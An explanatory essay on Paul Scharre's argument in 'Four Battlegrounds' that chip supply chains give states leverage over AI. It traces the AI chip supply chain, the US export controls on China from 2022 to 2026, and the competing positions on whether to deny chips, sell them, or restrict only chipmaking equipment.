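# Paul Scharre's Four Battlegrounds on compute: chip chokepoints and US export controls on China

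## How AI chips are made and how the United States controls their export

Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) argues that four inputs will decide which countries lead in artificial intelligence: data, computing power (compute), talent and institutions. Compute depends on manufactured chips, and Scharre, a former US Army Ranger now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that control over chip supply chains gives a country leverage over its rivals. The United States has been using that leverage against China through a series of export rules since October 2022.

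### One chip and its suppliers

An AI chip does the same simple arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once, which is most of the work of training and running an AI model. AI chips are usually graphics processing units (GPUs). Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, is a good example.

Nvidia designs the H100 in California but owns no chip factory. AMD sells rival chips, Google and Amazon design their own, and so do Huawei and Cambricon in China. Customers stay with Nvidia mostly because of its software. Programmers write AI code on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and a customer who leaves has to re-solve many hard problems that CUDA already solves. In an October 2022 analysis, *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, attributed much of Nvidia's 95 per cent share of AI chip sales in China (a broker's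 estimate) to this difficulty of switching. Chip designers in turn depend on electronic design automation software, without which nobody can lay out tens of billions of transistors. Three firms lead that market: Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor Graphics, a subsidiary of Siemens. All three have most of their staff in the United States.

The finished design goes to a foundry, a firm that manufactures chips for other firms. TSMC of Taiwan makes the H100, putting 80 billion transistors on an 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon, called the die. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States are the only other companies at the leading edge, and TSMC makes most of the world's supply. Each foundry has its own design rules, so a customer that switches has to redo much of its design. A newcomer would need a plant costing more than $20 billion, and then years of trial and error to reduce the share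 of defective chips.

TSMC prints the finest layers of its chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, supplies. ASML worked on the technology for about two decades. Its machines fire a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second to produce light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, then steer that light with mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. The light source comes from an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, which gives American regulators some control over the machines. The older method, deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, uses light of 193 nanometres in its most advanced form, and ASML shares the DUV market with Nikon and Canon of Japan. A foundry can make fairly advanced chips with DUV by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and causes more defects.

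Between exposures, other machines deposit thin films, etch them and inspect the result. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASM International in the Netherlands supply most of these machines, and a given step often has only two or three credible vendors. No advanced chip plant runs without American equipment, according to CSIS, and plants still depend on the vendors after the sale, because the vendors' engineers have to be on site to advise, troubleshoot and repair.

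An AI processor would sit idle much of the time if it relied on ordinary memory, so TSMC mounts high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it in the same package. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States are the only firms that mass-produce HBM at the level Nvidia buys. They thin each memory chip, run thousands of vertical connections through it and stack eight or more chips, and one bad layer can spoil the stack.

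A step in chip production is a chokepoint when so few firms perform it that a government with power over them can cut off everyone downstream. Several of the tightest chokepoints are outside the United States, in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, but American law reaches the firms there because they all use American software and machines.

### The rule of 7 October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, used to restrict sales to particular buyers. In 2015 the US government stopped Intel from selling its fast Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres. According to CSIS, the centres bought them through shell companies and kept building new machines with them. In October 2022 BIS began applying controls to China as a whole.

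*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a licence to send anyone in China a chip above a set performance level or a computer that contains one. BIS reviews most applications under a "presumption of denial", so in practice the requirement is a ban. BIS gave mainly military reasons (the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and faster command decisions) but also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens.

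A ban on chips alone would have left China free to make its own, and much of the rule is about factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists the cut-offs. They catch a plant in China that makes any of the following:

- logic chips with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below;
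- DRAM, a computer's working memory, with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less;
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

A supplier needs a licence for any item covered by US export rules, however ordinary, if it knows the item is for such a plant. BIS applies a presumption of denial to Chinese-owned plants and decides case by case for multinationals' plants. The rule also restricts parts for Chinese firms that try to build their own chipmaking equipment.

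The controls also apply to "US persons", roughly US citizens, permanent residents and companies. Such persons need a licence to ship, help to ship or service items for those advanced plants, even if the item itself is not subject to US export law. Earlier controls of this sort generally applied only if the person knew of a forbidden end use. BIS dropped that condition, arguing that China's policy of fusing civilian and military industry makes such knowledge hard to obtain. Within days ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

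The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to chips made outside the United States. Suppose a Chinese company designs a chip above the limit and orders it from TSMC. TSMC's plant runs on American machines, and the designers probably used American software, so the chip legally counts as a "direct product" of American technology even though it never enters the United States. TSMC needs a licence from BIS if it knows that the chip, or a computer containing it, is going to China. A foundry that ignored this would risk losing its supply of American equipment. BIS wrote new versions of the rule for advanced chips and for supercomputers. It also widened an existing version for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, its register of foreign parties that need a licence for American goods. CSIS took the change to mean that those 28 could no longer have chips of any type made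 abroad.

These controls did not fully cover machines built by Dutch and Japanese firms, so BIS needed their governments' cooperation. The Netherlands had kept ASML from shipping EUV machines to China since 2019, and in January 2023 both countries agreed with the United States to go further. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment on 23 July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same on 1 September for ASML's more advanced DUV machines and some deposition tools. Neither government named China as the target. In October 2023, BIS extended its own equipment controls to some slightly older ASML DUV machines bound for advanced Chinese plants. The Dutch government took over the licensing of those machines in September 2024.

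### Working the thresholds

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence if it met both a speed threshold and a transfer-rate threshold. It met the speed threshold if its trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, came to 4,800 or more. Since 2023 this product has been called total processing performance, or TPP. Multiplying by bit length stops a chip from looking faster merely because it works with shorter numbers. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both reach 4,800. The transfer-rate threshold was at least 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips. Training a large model takes many chips working together, and BIS was trying to control chips suited to that without restricting the powerful chips used singly in games consoles.

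Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Multiplying 624 by the 8 bits gives 4,992, and the chip's transfer rate was exactly 600, so it needed a licence. Within weeks Nvidia was legally offering Chinese customers the A800, the same processor with the transfer rate cut to 400. The H800 was an H100 modified in the same way.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that such chips could do nearly as well at training AI models, and in October 2023 it rewrote the test. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November of that year, replaces the transfer rate with performance density, a rough proxy for how modern a chip is. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres, excluding the HBM stacks. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University,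 officials probably wanted to cover chips with a TPP below 4,800 because a buyer could compensate for slower chips by using more of them. Lowering the TPP limit alone, however, would also have restricted gaming chips and obsolete ones.

A data-centre chip now needs a full licence if its TPP is 4,800 or more, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. For some chips below these thresholds, the exporter must instead notify BIS 25 days before shipping to China and can go ahead if BIS does not object. This applies to data-centre chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Chips for other uses, such as gaming, are covered only if their TPP is 4,800 or more, and they need only the notification.

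| Chip | TPP | Transfer rate (GB/s) | Die (mm²) | Density | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 × 8 = 4,992 | 600 | 826 | 6.0 | licence | licence |
| A800 | 624 × 8 = 4,992 | 400 | 826 | 6.0 | free | licence |
| H100 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 900 | 814 | 19.4 | licence | licence |
| H800 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 400 | 814 | 19.4 | free | licence |
| H20 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 900 | 814 | 2.9 | free | free |

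The H20, Nvidia's answer to the 2023 rule, falls just below the rule's notification thresholds. Nvidia kept the large H100 die but only about 15 per cent of its 16-bit speed. The H20's TPP of 2,368 is 32 short of the point where the notification band begins for chips of middling density. The other way into the band requires a density of 3.2, and the H20's is 2.9 (2,368 divided by a die area of 814 square millimetres). The large die kept the chip out of the band, since the same speed on a die of 740 square millimetres or less would have required notification. Because the 2023 limits did not cover memory bandwidth, Nvidia could also give the H20 more and faster HBM than the original H100 had.

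BIS also extended the licence requirements for chips to 43 more countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, and to Chinese companies operating abroad. A Tencent subsidiary in Germany, for example, would need a licence for an H100. BIS told foundries to treat a design with more than 50 billion transistors that will also carry HBM as a warning sign. As CSET pointed out at the time, a Chinese company could still rent the same chips from an American or other foreign cloud provider.

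### From memory chips to rented ones

On 2 December 2024 BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), setting a limit in bandwidth per square millimetre that every HBM stack then in production exceeded. The control applied to loose stacks and not to those already inside a permitted chip, so the H20 could still be exported. The same package controlled 24 more kinds of chipmaking equipment and three kinds of software, and added 140 firms and other organisations, many of them Chinese toolmakers, to the Entity List. A new foreign direct product rule covered equipment made abroad, with exemptions for countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that had their own controls.

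The Biden administration issued two more rules in its last week, in January 2025. One dealt with foundries, which had largely relied on what customers told them about a chip. Under this rule, BIS presumed that any advanced logic chip at 16 or 14 nanometres or below was a restricted data-centre chip unless the foundry could show otherwise, for example because BIS had approved the designer. The other, the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export advanced chips to almost any country, with generous terms for 18 allies, quantity caps for most other countries and refusal for China and others under an American arms embargo. It also put the first export controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the law firm Sandler,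 Travis & Rosenberg.

On 13 May 2025 BIS, now under the Trump administration, announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. On the same day it warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked breaking US export controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The formal rescission took another eighteen months, and lawyers were unsure which parts of the rule still applied. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that BIS had to issue guidance on 31 May 2026 that the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries was still in force.

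The US government restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 to China and then reversed itself, without publishing a rule for either change. BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single exporter by notifying it directly. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20, and any chip matching its memory or interconnect bandwidth, now needed a licence for China. In July the administration promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

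On 29 September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by those already on it, under the so-called Affiliates Rule. It reversed course again after a trade truce with Beijing, suspending the extension from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026. In return, China eased its own export controls on rare earths, gallium, germanium and other minerals, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*.

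President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. This was a much larger step than allowing sales of the H20, because the H200, an H100 processor with more memory, has a TPP of 15,832, more than six times the H20's. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January, turned the decision into a regulation. It replaces the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of roughly 20,900, also qualifies for this review.

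In return, the exporter must certify that there is enough of the chip for American buyers and that production for China will not take foundry capacity from them. It must also certify that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips, which means that chips from Taiwan enter the country and become liable to a 25 per cent tariff. The Chinese importer must vet its own customers and keep barred organisations from using the chips over a network, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describes.

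The next rule, which BIS filed on 16 November 2026 and which took effect on 19 November, also covered use over a network. When a firm in Shenzhen rents computing time in Malaysia, no chip crosses a border and there is no export to license, so BIS regulated what the data centre does with its chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule works. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another arms-embargoed country. Significant means an aggregate TPP above 12,000,000, or about 758 H100s. Sites that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a large customer across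 several buildings. A data centre that bought its chips for local customers also needs a licence before it gives Chinese customers access above the limit.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the writing of the rule, unusually, to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Besides addressing remote access, the rule adds licence requirements for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that the chips will be illegally diverted to forbidden buyers. Qualifying American companies in those countries are exempt. The rule also gives foundries fewer ways to show that a chip is not restricted, and finally deletes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. Data centres already above the limit for Chinese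 customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

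## Scharre's case for compute as the input a state can control

*Four Battlegrounds* came out in February 2023. Noah Smith, an economist who reviewed it in Noahpinion's *Three more books about the technology wars*, wrote that it "only spends a little time" on AI's need for advanced chips, but thought the implication was that competition in AI could come down to competition in chips. Scharre went through the reasoning soon afterwards in an interview, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition, With Paul Scharre*. It comes to this:

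1. Advanced AI takes very large amounts of compute.
2. Algorithms spread too easily for a government to control, and data gathered for one task is of little use for another.
3. Compute comes from chips, which are physical goods with few suppliers.
4. The United States and its allies hold the steps that those suppliers cannot do without.
5. So the United States can hold back a rival's AI by withholding chips.

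Others had made similar arguments before Scharre. Ben Buchanan, then at Georgetown University and later in the Biden White House, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in August 2020 that American policy paid too much attention to data and too little to computing power.

### How much compute AI needs

Scharre said in the Council on Foreign Relations interview that models like ChatGPT take thousands of GPUs running for weeks, and that without them China "simply can't compete" at the most advanced level. The trend in training compute supports his claim about the hardware these models need. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, estimate that the compute used to train leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. Labs keep buying chips because the resulting improvement in their models is fairly predictable. Scharre (2024) explains in *Future-Proofing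 Frontier AI Regulation* that a model's errors on test data fall smoothly as developers increase its size, training data and compute.

The Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to undermine this case in December 2024, when it reported training a model about as good as OpenAI's GPT-4 for $5.6 million. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) describes that figure as a challenge to assumptions about what frontier AI requires. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) goes further and suggests that the controls may be speeding up China's progress, since its engineers are learning to do more with less computing power.

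But DeepSeek's cost was close to what Scharre had projected nine months earlier. He started from $50 million for GPT-4's final training run in 2022 and projected that by 2024 an equally good model would cost $7 million with better algorithms alone, or $4 million with better chips as well. DeepSeek's figure lies between the two. The cost of reaching any fixed level of ability was falling fast for everybody, and we can infer little from that about how much compute the next leading model will need.

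More efficient algorithms also make each chip more valuable. In the report's terms, effective compute is physical compute times algorithmic efficiency. If two labs use the same methods and one has ten times the chips, it has ten times the effective compute, however good the methods are. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, rejected the idea that DeepSeek had made export controls irrelevant. He told ChinaTalk that the company itself had named the controls as its main bottleneck.

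### Algorithms and data

Algorithms are ideas that researchers publish, discuss and take to new jobs. Developers also give whole models away. Scharre noted in 2024 that an open-source version of a breakthrough in language or image generation could appear within about seven months.

The spread of algorithms makes chips look like the better thing to control, but it also weakens the control. If Chinese labs can use every improvement in algorithms, they need fewer chips each year to reach a given level of performance. Leading American labs have started to keep their methods secret, which would slow the spread. But to the extent they succeed, algorithms also become something a country can withhold, which weakens the case for singling out compute.

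On data, Scharre rejected the common view that China must win because it has more internet users and fewer scruples about privacy. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that a company's user count is what matters, and that American companies have users all over the world. Facebook and YouTube each had more than 2 billion, while China's WeChat had 1.2 billion. Data also isn't interchangeable the way oil is. Better data on Chinese faces doesn't help a system recognise other faces or help anyone train an AI fighter pilot.

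That describes facial recognition well but chatbots less well, since they learn from a huge mixture of text and can then do many different tasks. Most of that text is on the open web, where labs in both countries can collect it, so a government still has little to withhold, though for a different reason than Scharre gave.

### Few suppliers, most of them in allied countries

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the general case that states can control chips because officials can detect them, count them and keep them from particular users, and because very few companies make them. Scharre's own example is Taiwan, which makes 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. He has called it the "Saudi Arabia" of compute.

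The comparison with oil is apt in that the chip supply is also in a dangerous place. As Scharre pointed out in the same interview, the Chinese Communist Party has pledged to take Taiwan by force if necessary. The comparison is less apt for the effects of losing that supply, because chips aren't used up the way oil is, and a data centre that can't buy new ones still has its old ones.

The Stimson Center's *The "Chokepoint" Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* raises a more basic objection, that nobody had properly defined a chokepoint or tested the idea before it became the basis of policy. The essay traces the idea to articles that Carrick Flynn and Saif Khan of CSET published in 2020. A national commission on AI, which had no members from the chip industry, took it up the next year. The complaint about definition has some force. It is easy to define a chokepoint as a step with very few suppliers,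 but a government also needs to know how long a determined customer would take to find or build another supplier, and it can't learn that by counting today's suppliers.

Scharre writes that companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands hold 90 per cent of the world market for chipmaking machines. Market share is weak evidence of control, because a firm can sell most of the world's machines without being the only one able to make them. ASML's monopoly on EUV lithography and the difficulty of copying such machines are better evidence. Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, told Levitz (2022), in *Biden's New Cold War Against China Could Backfire*, that China would not be making the tools it needed "anytime soon". Getting a machine to work once is not enough, because it has to run almost all the time with almost perfect accuracy.

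The three countries also have to act together. Scharre warned in the same article that leading foreign toolmakers could replace their American components if they had enough reason to. *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* (2023), written by a CNAS colleague of Scharre's for War on the Rocks, called the October 2022 controls a risky gamble because Washington had imposed them without any other country's support. Japan and the Netherlands agreed to join in late January 2023. Scharre's argument depends on both countries staying, and each has companies that lose sales because of the controls.

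### From Huawei to AI labs

Scharre's main evidence that these chokepoints give the US leverage is Huawei. In 2020 the US government used foreign chip plants' reliance on American technology to cut the company off from advanced chips. Scharre says in *To Stay Ahead of China in AI*, an essay he wrote for TIME after the book came out, that this crippled Huawei's 5G business worldwide.

The Huawei case showed that the United States could stop a foundry in Taiwan from serving a customer in China. But Huawei needed more chips for every piece of equipment it sold, whereas an AI lab uses the same chips for years. A cut-off would hurt the lab slowly, as its rivals bought better chips. Huawei also found another supplier. In September 2023 it announced a phone with a chip that outside experts traced to a 7-nanometre process at SMIC, a Chinese foundry. Scharre took this as a sign that the controls might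 slow Chinese chipmaking without stopping it, though he doubted that SMIC could make such chips cheaply or in large numbers.

He also cites China's chip imports, worth more than $400 billion a year. The figure covers chips of every kind, including those for phones and cars, so China spends far less than that on AI chips. Scharre uses the figure in the Council on Foreign Relations interview to show how vulnerable China is, but in the TIME essay he uses it to show how much foreign companies stand to gain by removing American technology from their products so they can keep selling to China.

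### Why Scharre called the controls "a mistake"

Scharre opposed the controls of October 2022, even though he thinks chips give the United States this much power. On 13 January 2023, six weeks before the book appeared, he published *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China* (2023) in Foreign Policy. He called the new policy "a mistake" that would harm American security by giving up long-term leverage over Chinese AI and speeding up China's drive to make its own chips.

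The controls followed a change in US aims. The United States had previously restricted exports that had a military purpose or threatened its advantage in commercial technologies with possible military uses, according to CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023). In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead of China was no longer enough and that the lead should be as large as possible. Scharre wanted to keep China buying American technology so that the United States could cut it off when it needed to.

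The TIME essay says more about how the policy could go wrong. Foreign chip companies have a reason to stop using American technology, and Chinese cloud companies have a reason to buy from Chinese suppliers, who won't be cut off by Washington. The controls will also cover more of the market every year if the performance limit stays fixed while chips improve. Scharre would instead let Chinese commercial companies buy foreign chips made with American technology, but block sales for military use or human rights abuses.

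The United States had tried something like this in 2015, when it barred Chinese military centres from buying Intel's processors, but the centres got them through shell companies. In his essay, Scharre considers the worry that civilian AI in China will end up helping the military, but calls it a mistake to treat every tie between American and Chinese researchers with suspicion for that reason. He may be right about researchers, but that doesn't explain how an exporter would know where a chip ends up. This is the weakest part of the proposal, because without a way to check the buyer, a ban on military sales depends mostly on voluntary compliance.

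Scharre's colleagues have also questioned whether selling chips creates dependence. A CNAS commentary in Just Security (2025) called Nvidia's chips "less of an addiction than a gateway drug". It pointed out that Google DeepMind relied on Nvidia's GPUs for early breakthroughs but now trains its Gemini models on Google's own chips. If an American lab could leave Nvidia with no political pressure to do so, Chinese labs under such pressure probably could too.

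### Chips and the machines that make them

Scharre sounded much more favourable in the Council on Foreign Relations interview. He called the restrictions on manufacturing tools and software the "linchpin" of the policy and said they would "effectively freeze China out" of building advanced chips. This is hard to reconcile with the January article, because a ban on buying advanced chips can't do much to speed China's independence if China can't build them.

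Timing may be part of the explanation. When the article appeared, Japan and the Netherlands had not yet agreed to join the controls, and Scharre had recently warned that their toolmakers might replace American parts. By the time of the interview, he could point to their agreement. He was also answering a different question, whether the controls would work, and a policy can work for several years and still be unwise.

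Scharre could also consistently oppose the ban on chips and support the ban on chipmaking machines. Selling China chips gives its companies less reason to develop their own, and withholding the machines makes it harder for them to do so. Both policies preserve China's dependence. The article's main complaint, about cutting off access to advanced chips, fits this reading. The TIME essay fits it less well, because in it Scharre lists the equipment controls alongside the chip controls as part of a tightening that "risks going too far".

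### What it costs to be stuck with old chips

The January article also says that the value of being able to deny China advanced chips is "growing exponentially". If we assume that the computing power a dollar buys grows by 40 per cent a year, a buyer who can get only today's chips pays 1.4 times as much as its rivals for the same computation after one year, and about 3.8 times as much after four (1.4 to the fourth power).

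Scharre did a version of this calculation in 2024. He took an estimate that the performance per dollar of AI chips doubles every 2.1 years, or grows about 39 per cent a year, and imagined a lab limited to 2020-level chips. Nvidia released the A100 that year. The first three columns below give his projections. The last two follow from his growth rates, including his estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every 8.4 months.

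| Year | Leading model, current chips | Same model, 2020 chips | Cost multiple | Delay until algorithms make up the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $50 million | $100 million | 1.9 | 8 months |
| 2024 | $280 million | $1 billion | 3.7 | 16 months |
| 2025 | $650 million | over $3 billion | 5.2 | 20 months |
| 2026 | $1.5 billion | over $10 billion | 7.2 | 24 months |
| 2028 | about $9 billion | $120 billion | 14 | 32 months |

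The cost multiple grows exponentially, as Scharre said, but the delay grows by only four months a year. Algorithms improve three times as fast as chips in this model, so a lab with 2020 chips can make up for three years of missed hardware improvements by waiting one year and then spending what the leader originally spent. By 2027 the cost multiple is ten and the delay is a little over two years, consistent with the report's estimate that restricted labs would be two to three years behind. How much that delay matters depends on what the leader can do in that time.

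These are projections for controls that work perfectly. They leave out smuggling, Chinese-made chips and the roughly 100,000 A800s and H800s that Nvidia sold to Chinese companies before the rules covered those chips, all of which would reduce the gap. They also leave out the difficulty of making very large numbers of old chips work together, which would increase the gap.

The arithmetic doesn't support waiting to impose controls, either, because the cost multiple depends on the age of the best chip a buyer can get. If the United States had sold freely until 2026 and then stopped, Chinese labs would have started with 2026 chips and no disadvantage, and would not have reached a multiple of 3.7 until 2030. More money would have been at stake by then, and perhaps the threat would have been more frightening. But the argument for waiting has to depend on Scharre's other claim, that cutting China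 off early makes it independent sooner.

### Scharre's position since 2023

In his statement to CNAS (2023) when BIS tightened the rules in October 2023, Scharre no longer called the policy a mistake. He described a "difficult balancing act" of restricting China's access without giving companies elsewhere a reason to "de-Americanize" their supply chains. He still worried about this, but he now also called an American edge in advanced chips "absolutely essential" and said the rules would have to keep changing as the technology did.

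In the same collection, his colleague Vivek Chilukuri thought that the United States could not stop China from getting advanced chips, just as it could not stop North Korea from getting a nuclear weapon, and that the main question was how long it could slow China down. Another colleague, Tim Fist, noted that a designer could get under the new density limit by adding spare silicon. Nvidia's H20 soon benefited from this because its die was large and mostly throttled.

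The 2024 report is largely about how to make compute controls work. Scharre wrote that the government would have to reduce large-scale smuggling and stop Chinese labs from using big computing clusters through cloud providers or data centres abroad. He also suggested controls on trained models, since a lab that can download a model doesn't need to train its own. The AI Diffusion Rule included such a control, but BIS never enforced it.

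Even with such measures, Scharre expected controls to slow but not stop the spread of AI capabilities, and expected China to get around the chip controls eventually. Charles Wessner reached a similar conclusion about delay in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026). Scharre does not seem to have disowned the earlier article, since the show notes for the CNAS podcast *Biden's Big Bet to Control AI Diffusion with Paul Scharre* (2025) still listed it as recommended reading.

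The January 2026 decision to allow sales of the H200 moved American policy some way towards what that article had advocated, though with a 25 per cent charge that Scharre had not proposed. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) stressed that the chip was significantly better than anything China could get at home. The H200's processor dates from 2022, so a lab that could buy as many as it liked would have chips four years old in 2026 instead of six. As a rough estimate from Scharre's model, its cost multiple would fall from about seven to just under four.

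## The rival positions: deny, sell, or control only the machines

Some of Scharre's critics would deny China both chips and chipmaking machines, some would sell it the chips, and some would sell the chips but withhold the machines. Others doubt that any chokepoint lasts long enough to justify its drawbacks.

### Deny both

The Stimson Center quotes Jake Sullivan as wanting "as large of a lead as possible". He described the method as a high fence around a small yard, meaning strict controls on a few technologies. Defenders of that policy have to answer the obvious objection that a country that can't buy chips will learn to make them.

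Gregory Allen, a CSIS adviser who used to direct strategy at the Pentagon's AI centre, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) that China will try to make its own chips whatever the United States does. He pointed to solar cells and electric cars, two industries in which open trade did not keep China dependent. The United States put no export controls on the equipment for making solar cells, and China now dominates the production of both the cells and the equipment. The Chinese suppliers that Tesla developed for its Shanghai factory now serve its Chinese competitors, which have also hired most of Tesla's early Chinese staff.

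Allen then asked the senators to imagine that the United States sold China as many nuclear submarines as it wanted. In his scenario, China would buy them, take them apart and keep funding its own shipyards, because it would never trust the supply to last. The comparison fits China's distrust of American supply, but it fits the buyers less well. Only governments buy nuclear submarines, whereas most buyers of AI chips are companies, which will usually choose the best product over a domestic one if their government lets them. Taking apart an AI chip also teaches an engineer less than taking apart a submarine, because it doesn't show how to print billions of transistors without defects.

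Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, argued in January 2026 that if China is going to build its own chip industry anyway, selling it chips only helps it in the meantime. He expects China to need many years to develop its own chips and thinks American sales would give it "a big boost during that time", according to a post quoted in AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), an Associated Press report. Amodei has a commercial interest in limiting sales because his company competes with Chinese AI labs, while Nvidia's chief executive has a commercial interest in allowing them.

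In *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, Matt Pottinger (2026), a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, says he would be happy to see China spend hundreds of billions of dollars reinventing American technology only to stay in second place. Testifying the day before the H200 rule took effect, he called the decision to sell the chip "disastrous".

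Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, is even more concerned about chipmaking equipment than about finished chips. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, told the Senate Banking Committee that finished chips give China compute now, but the equipment would let it make its own later. He backs several bills to tighten export controls. The AI Overwatch Act would write the limits on chips into law and require the Commerce Department to certify sensitive licences to Congress. The MATCH Act would press Japan and the Netherlands to match American equipment controls and, if they refused, would extend US law to their companies' products.

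Allen supplies some of the evidence against this position. In April 2018 the US government cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from American parts, which he says made a "massive impression" on China's leaders. The next year the memory maker YMTC and its suppliers assigned more than 800 people full-time to removing American technology from its production, although no significant US controls applied to YMTC yet. Allen replies that wanting to replace American technology isn't the same as being able to.

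But controls can help with the ability too, by giving Chinese suppliers customers. In the Stimson Center essay, Ansgar Baums writes that China set up a chip fund of roughly $20 billion in 2014 and added $32 billion in 2019, with little result. Chinese companies ignored local suppliers because they could buy better and cheaper products abroad. The controls took that choice away, so Chinese toolmakers now had customers who needed them to succeed. Those customers also gave them a way to improve, since toolmakers refine their machines largely by seeing how they fail in a customer's factory.

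Solar cells and electric cars show that China can build an industry without being provoked, but it might still build one faster when provoked. Allen has better evidence in a 2024 Bernstein Research analysis, which compared China's progress with the targets Beijing had set in 2015. China was doing well in chip design and manufacturing and worse in equipment and materials. Allen thinks this pattern reflects how difficult each technology is, because the areas where China advanced most were not those where the United States had applied controls most forcefully.

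### Sell the chips

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote in his statement to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, and that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and in the largest numbers (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). The statement doesn't specify what Nvidia should sell to China. Under questioning, Huang said he wanted American companies to sell older generations of chips around the world, according to IANS's *Huang says US should keep newest AI chips first, let older compete* (2026). When Senator Katie Britt asked whether that meant China, yes or no, he said it was "more nuanced than that".

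Huang argues that a ban protects Chinese chipmakers from their strongest competitor. He told investors in 2025 that this strengthens them abroad as well as at home, according to AsiaOne. This could happen largely through software. Chinese programmers who can buy Nvidia's chips stay with its CUDA platform. If they can't buy them, they write for Huawei's chips instead, find the faults and build the missing tools. Huawei then has a tested software platform, paid for by customers who had no alternative, that it can offer to buyers in other countries.

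Huang says Nvidia has gone from dominating the Chinese market to having "practically zero" of it. He also told senators that more sales abroad mean more tax revenue, and so more money for the American military. Senator Kevin Cramer asked whether the United States should also sell China nuclear missiles and fighter jets. Huang said it shouldn't, and that older chips were far inferior to those in the United States.

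Members of the Trump administration have backed his argument for selling, but with a limit on how advanced the chips can be. President Trump said he had discussed chip purchases with Xi Jinping in October 2025, but not Blackwell, the generation after the H200, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). A White House spokesman quoted in *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) said the most advanced chips must go to American innovators, not "Chinese shell companies".

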